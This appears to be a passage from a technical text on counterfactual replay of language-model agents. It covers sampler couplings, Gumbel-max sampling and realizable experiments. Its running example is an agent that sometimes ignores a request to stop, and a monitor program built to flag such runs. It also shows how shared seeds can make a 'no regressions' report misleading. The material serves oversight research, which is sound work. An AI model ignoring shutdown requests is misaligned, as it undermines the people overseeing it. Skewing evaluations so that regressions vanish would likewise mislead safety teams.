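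A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, uses random numbers to pick one. Suppose the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 if somebody has asked and 0.1 if nobody has. Let u be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here are three samplers that the programmer might find in the code:

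| Sampler | Obeying | Always stops | Never stops | Contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if u is below the probability | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| The same when asked, but with 1 − u in place of u when not asked | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| A separate random number for each case | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |

With the first sampler, the agent stops in both cases if u is below 0.1. If u is between 0.1 and 0.9, it stops only when asked, and if u is above 0.9, it stops in neither case. With the second sampler, if u is below 0.9, the agent stops only when asked, and if u is above 0.9, it stops only when not asked. The first sampler produces model B and the second produces model A. The third model describes a program that computes its seed from the text of the conversation, so changing the instruction also changes the random numbers.

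In normal use, each run either contains a request or doesn't, and 1 − u is as evenly spread as u, so all three agents stop in 90% of runs when asked and 10% when not. They differ when the runs in which somebody asked and the agent kept going are replayed without the request. The agent then stops in none of them with the first sampler, in all of them with the second and in 10% with the third. Each result is correct for the whole program, but the replay measures a property of the sampler, because the network is the same in all three agents.

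### When the choice of sampler matters

This fact is irrelevant to deciding whether to deploy the agent, but it matters when two runs actually happen. Suppose designers run two copies of the agent and shut the system down if either copy chooses to stop. If the copies share a seed, both ignore a request in 10% of cases, so the second copy adds no protection. With separate seeds, both fail in 1% of cases. If one copy uses u and the other uses 1 − u, they never fail together. This is an ordinary single-world claim, since both copies receive the same request and designers could see the difference in the logs.

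Comparing two versions of an agent is less straightforward because the result can depend on how their random numbers are paired. Suppose retraining raises the rate of stopping when asked from 90% to 95%. A safety team might count regressions, the cases where the old version stops and the new one doesn't. The regression rate is 0% if both versions use the same u, 4.5% if they use separate seeds, and 5% if one uses u and the other uses 1 − u. A report of "no regressions" could therefore be true only because the team ran both versions with the same u.

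The average improvement is five percentage points in all three cases, and estimating it to a given precision takes about 65% fewer runs with shared random numbers than with separate seeds, because most of the random variation cancels. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this on benchmark questions in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. They needed up to 75% fewer samples when the models were similar, but saved almost none when the models were very different.

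They also show that sharing random numbers can change a ranking based on win rates, even with unlimited data. In their example, three models answer two prompts, and the preferred answer has these probabilities:

| Model | First prompt | Second prompt | Average win rate, separate numbers | Average win rate, shared numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
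| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 1 ranks last with separate random numbers and first with shared ones. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suspect that some models' advantage in existing rankings comes from the randomness of their answers. But the shared-number ranking also depends on a coupling. Ranking the models by their average rates of giving the preferred answer (0.70, 0.69 and 0.695) requires no coupling, and in this example it agrees with the shared-number ranking.

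An engineer investigating one failure can often avoid relying on the sampler too. The engineer can restore the state at any step, change the instruction and read the network's probabilities directly. In the example, the request raised the probability of stopping from 0.1 to 0.9, and this run was among the 10% in which the agent doesn't stop. That explanation is the same for all three samplers. If the request had lowered the probability, something in the network would be reacting against requests.

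The ambiguity also disappears if the agent always picks the most likely token, because it then uses no random numbers and a replay with a changed instruction has only one possible result. However, *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models perform worse when they generate text this way.

### Gumbel-max sampling

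With thousands of possible tokens, there are many more ways to couple two worlds. The most popular is *Gumbel-max* sampling. The sampler takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds an independent random number from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the t that maximises log p(t) + g(t).

Each token t is then chosen with probability p(t). To obtain a counterfactual text, we keep the numbers g(t) for every position and recalculate the probabilities after the intervention.

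Restarting from the original seed doesn't always give each token the same random numbers. If we resume halfway through an answer, the generator gives a token in the middle the random numbers that the first token used. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the generator's state at every step. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, start from a finished text whose random numbers are lost. They draw a total for the chosen token, draw lower totals for all the others, and subtract each token's log-probability to get its noise. This is the noise update in Pearl's three steps, done token by token.

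Gumbel-max sampling is *counterfactually stable*, which means the replay switches from the original token to another only if the intervention has multiplied the other token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. With two options, Gumbel-max gives the same coupling as our first sampler. In that case, a request that makes stopping more likely can never cause the agent to carry on at that step, so an auditor who uses this method has ruled out contrary choices there before looking at any data.

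Chatzi and colleagues value stability because it keeps the counterfactual text close to the original. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their choice as an appeal to precedent and accept that other couplings are possible. The precedent is the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 described choices as comparisons between noisy impressions. If each token gets independent noise in this way, the noise has to be Gumbel to reproduce the model's probabilities.

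A better reason to use Gumbel-max for a program is that its code may actually sample this way. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements Gumbel-max. For an agent that uses this sampler, a Gumbel-max replay shows what the program would have produced. Moving the same network to a library with a different sampler would change the counterfactuals but not the agent's behaviour.

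A common alternative, *inverse transform sampling*, lays the tokens' probabilities end to end in a fixed order and picks the token on which u lands. Suppose an agent has three options:

| Option | Probability without a request | Probability with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Stop at once | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Save files, then stop | 0.25 | 0.40 |

In some runs without a request, the agent stopped at once. With Gumbel-max, it would have done the same in all of these runs if asked. With inverse transform sampling in the order of the table, it would have saved its files first in 60% of them. Swapping the last two rows reduces that figure to zero. The order of a word list could therefore change an auditor's conclusion about whether a request would have saved somebody's files.

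Chatzi and colleagues compared these two samplers on Llama 3 8B, replacing one token in each original answer and regenerating the rest. Both methods produced text closer to the original than a run with fresh random numbers, and Gumbel-max produced closer text than inverse transform sampling. The network and the interventions were the same, so the difference between the two methods came from the sampler. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a later project on student writing, makes the dependence on recovered noise adjustable to control how closely a new text resembles the original.

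### What replayed text has shown

Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to look for side effects of editing a model. They had GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b complete 500 sentences from the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, changed the models in various ways, and replayed the completions. MEMIT, the most precise editing method they tested, rewrites a single fact. After it changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, replayed sentences on unrelated subjects still differed from the originals by roughly 10% to 15%. Without an edit, the replay would have reproduced each sentence exactly, so the edit must have changed the network's probabilities. The size of the difference depends partly on the coupling.

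They also replayed 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. The edited model named Rome in 54.6% of the replays and Paris in the other 45.4%. These percentages are not estimates of the edited model's error rates in new conversations, because the replay reuses random numbers that favoured Paris. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of Paris from 0.9 to 0.4 and Rome is the only alternative. A Gumbel-max replay keeps Paris in 44% of the sentences that originally named it, whereas a fresh run names Paris 40% of the time.

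Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records, then changed each person's sex and replayed the model with the same random numbers. The men and women in the original records had the same median income. But with their sex changed, most of the men would have earned the same or less, and most of the women the same or more. With enough records, fresh random numbers would give the same average change in income. The share of people whose income changed is a cross-world quantity, though, so it could differ with another sampler.

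Even with Gumbel-max, a small edit can change much of a longer text. Chatzi and colleagues replayed a story about a Captain Lyra after renaming her Maeve. The new story began the same way but ended happily instead of sadly. Once a replay has chosen one different token, the network works from a different text, so the same random numbers may select unrelated words at later positions.

The coupling can disappear entirely if the agent makes its decision at different token positions with and without a request. Suppose that after a request, our agent first writes "comply" (with probability 0.9) or "finish" (0.1), then does what it wrote. Without a request, its first token is always "working", and its second is "stop" with probability 0.1. The decision then depends on the first position's random number if there is a request and on the second's if there isn't. These numbers are independent, so replaying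 with the same seed gives the bottom row of our first table, including 1% contrary runs. The result of replaying a whole run therefore depends on where the agent makes its decision as well as on how the sampler works.

### What one run can supply

Experiments on people can't be replayed, but they can do more than assign a treatment. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, call a distribution *realizable* if some sequence of physical actions draws samples from it. They assume that a unit, such as a patient or an episode, can go through each mechanism at most once. Even if an antidote reverses a drug's effects, the patient may have developed a tolerance, so a second trial is a trial on a new unit.

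They add to ordinary randomisation an action that changes the value a particular mechanism receives for a variable, while leaving the variable's natural value in place. In one example, auditors want to know whether a camera system issues speeding tickets because of a car's colour. Colour may also affect how fast the car goes, because other drivers react to it. The auditors recolour the car in the video, so the system sees a red car moving as it did when it was blue.

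If an experimenter can do this separately for every arrow in the graph, the distribution is realizable exactly when the claim does not depend on the same variable under two different interventions.

Suppose an agent consists of two programs that read the same message from an operator. The worker carries out the task and should stop when asked. The monitor raises an alarm (A = 1) if it predicts that the worker will ignore a future request to stop. The designers want to know whether alarms raised before any such request identify the runs in which the worker would ignore the request.

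| Distribution | Can one run supply it? | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|---|
| P(H, S_{H=1}) | Yes | Log the request and withhold it from the worker |
| P(A_{H=1}, S_{H=0}) | Yes | Show the request to the worker but not to the monitor |
| P(S_{H=0}, S_{H=1}) | No | The worker would have to decide twice |

The middle row is a cross-world claim in the original model, but it becomes single-world if the worker and the monitor are sent different versions of the message, as with the two copies of the progress report. Suppose the worker ignores 10% of requests and the monitor raises an alarm in 10% of runs without a request. Separate tests would give the same results whether the monitor catches every failure or none. Sending both versions in the same run measures how often the failures and alarms coincide. The two programs must keep the random streams they use in deployment, because giving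 both the same seed for the test could create an overlap or hide one.

The experiment fails if the worker tells the monitor about the request. It also fails if a third program reads the message first and passes a summary to both, because that program would have to process two versions of the message. Software can be run twice, but if the program uses random numbers, its sampler again determines how the two summaries are correlated.

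Raghavan and Bareinboim apply the same idea to a college that screens applications with two models, one for admission and one for financial aid. The college doesn't want an applicant's race to decide who is admitted but refused aid. It can measure the relevant joint distribution by sending each model a CV with a different name, provided only the name reveals race. In simulations, about half of 1,000 systems trained with penalties based on ordinary interventions still discriminated by more than the permitted 5%. Nearly all of those trained on the split-CV measure met the requirement.

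In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) treat such split inputs as actions a learner can choose. They use the causal graph to remove redundant or inferior combinations without losing the best one. They insist on listing the experimenter's capabilities, because a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined without being available as an action. For the agent above, this would mean listing which programs have separate message channels.

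### Independence in a simulator

Farquhar and colleagues concede that experiments cannot identify path-specific objectives over several steps, but add that counterfactual independence "can be assumed in simulated environments". Simulators don't have this independence automatically, though a programmer can arrange it by giving every variable its own stream of random numbers.

In the earlier two-feed example, feed d gives half of all users opinion 1, with which 80% would click on feed c, and the other half opinion 0, with which 40% would. Cross-world independence gave a total of 60%. Suppose a simulator uses one generator for everything. We run feed d, and the first random number determines the user's opinion. We then reset the seed, impose that opinion and run feed c. The program no longer needs a number for the opinion, so it uses the first number for the click:

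- If the first number is below 0.5, the user gets opinion 1 and clicks, because the number is also below 0.8.
- If it is 0.5 or more, the user gets opinion 0 and doesn't click, because the number isn't below 0.4.

The simulator gives 50% instead of 60%. Each feed on its own still produces the right frequencies, so comparing the simulator with real experiments would not reveal the dependence. Reading the code or repeating the second run with a fresh seed would reveal it.

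Separate streams don't determine which random numbers to use when one variable needs two values, as loyalty did in the example adapted from Avin and colleagues. With the figures from that example, the path-specific score is 5/6 if the simulator uses the same u for a user's loyalty under both feeds, 8/9 if it draws two independent numbers, and 1 if it uses u for one feed and 1 − u for the other.

The claim by Farquhar and colleagues is therefore true of a simulator whose programmer has made the necessary choices, which others can check, but it doesn't carry over to the users being simulated. If curiosity affects both how real people form opinions and what they click on, the simulator has independence only because its programmer left curiosity out. De Lara offers a way to separate these matters by fitting the testable distributions first and then choosing a coupling that leaves them unchanged.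 A designer could calculate a score under several couplings and see whether the preferred feed changes.

### The person in the loop

Obedience is easy to test by replay because the request is an input to the agent. We can't use replay to test whether the person would have made the request after reading a different progress report, because we can't restore them to the state they were in before they read the original, and they would still remember it when they read the new version.

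If a replayed agent writes something new, the recorded conversation doesn't show how the user would have answered, because the user was replying to the original message. A second language model can play the user, and a programmer can replay both models, but the result then describes the simulated user and its sampler rather than the real user. The agent's emails and purchases raise the same difficulty, since restoring the agent to an earlier state doesn't undo their effects on other people.

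*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) recommends resetting and rerunning a simulator where one is available. Otherwise, an analyst has to rely on knowledge of a population of similar agents, and without a suitable population the counterfactual question has no meaningful answer. An experimenter can take the same approach with users by showing blank reports to people with similar histories and counting how many ask the agent to stop. This estimates how likely such a person was to ask, but if the estimate is 50%, it doesn't identify which people would have asked.

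Split inputs help more here than replays do because each person has to react only once. For example, an experimenter can still give the person and the agent separate copies of the progress report. But no version of that experiment shows whether someone who asked after a blank report would also have asked after the full one.
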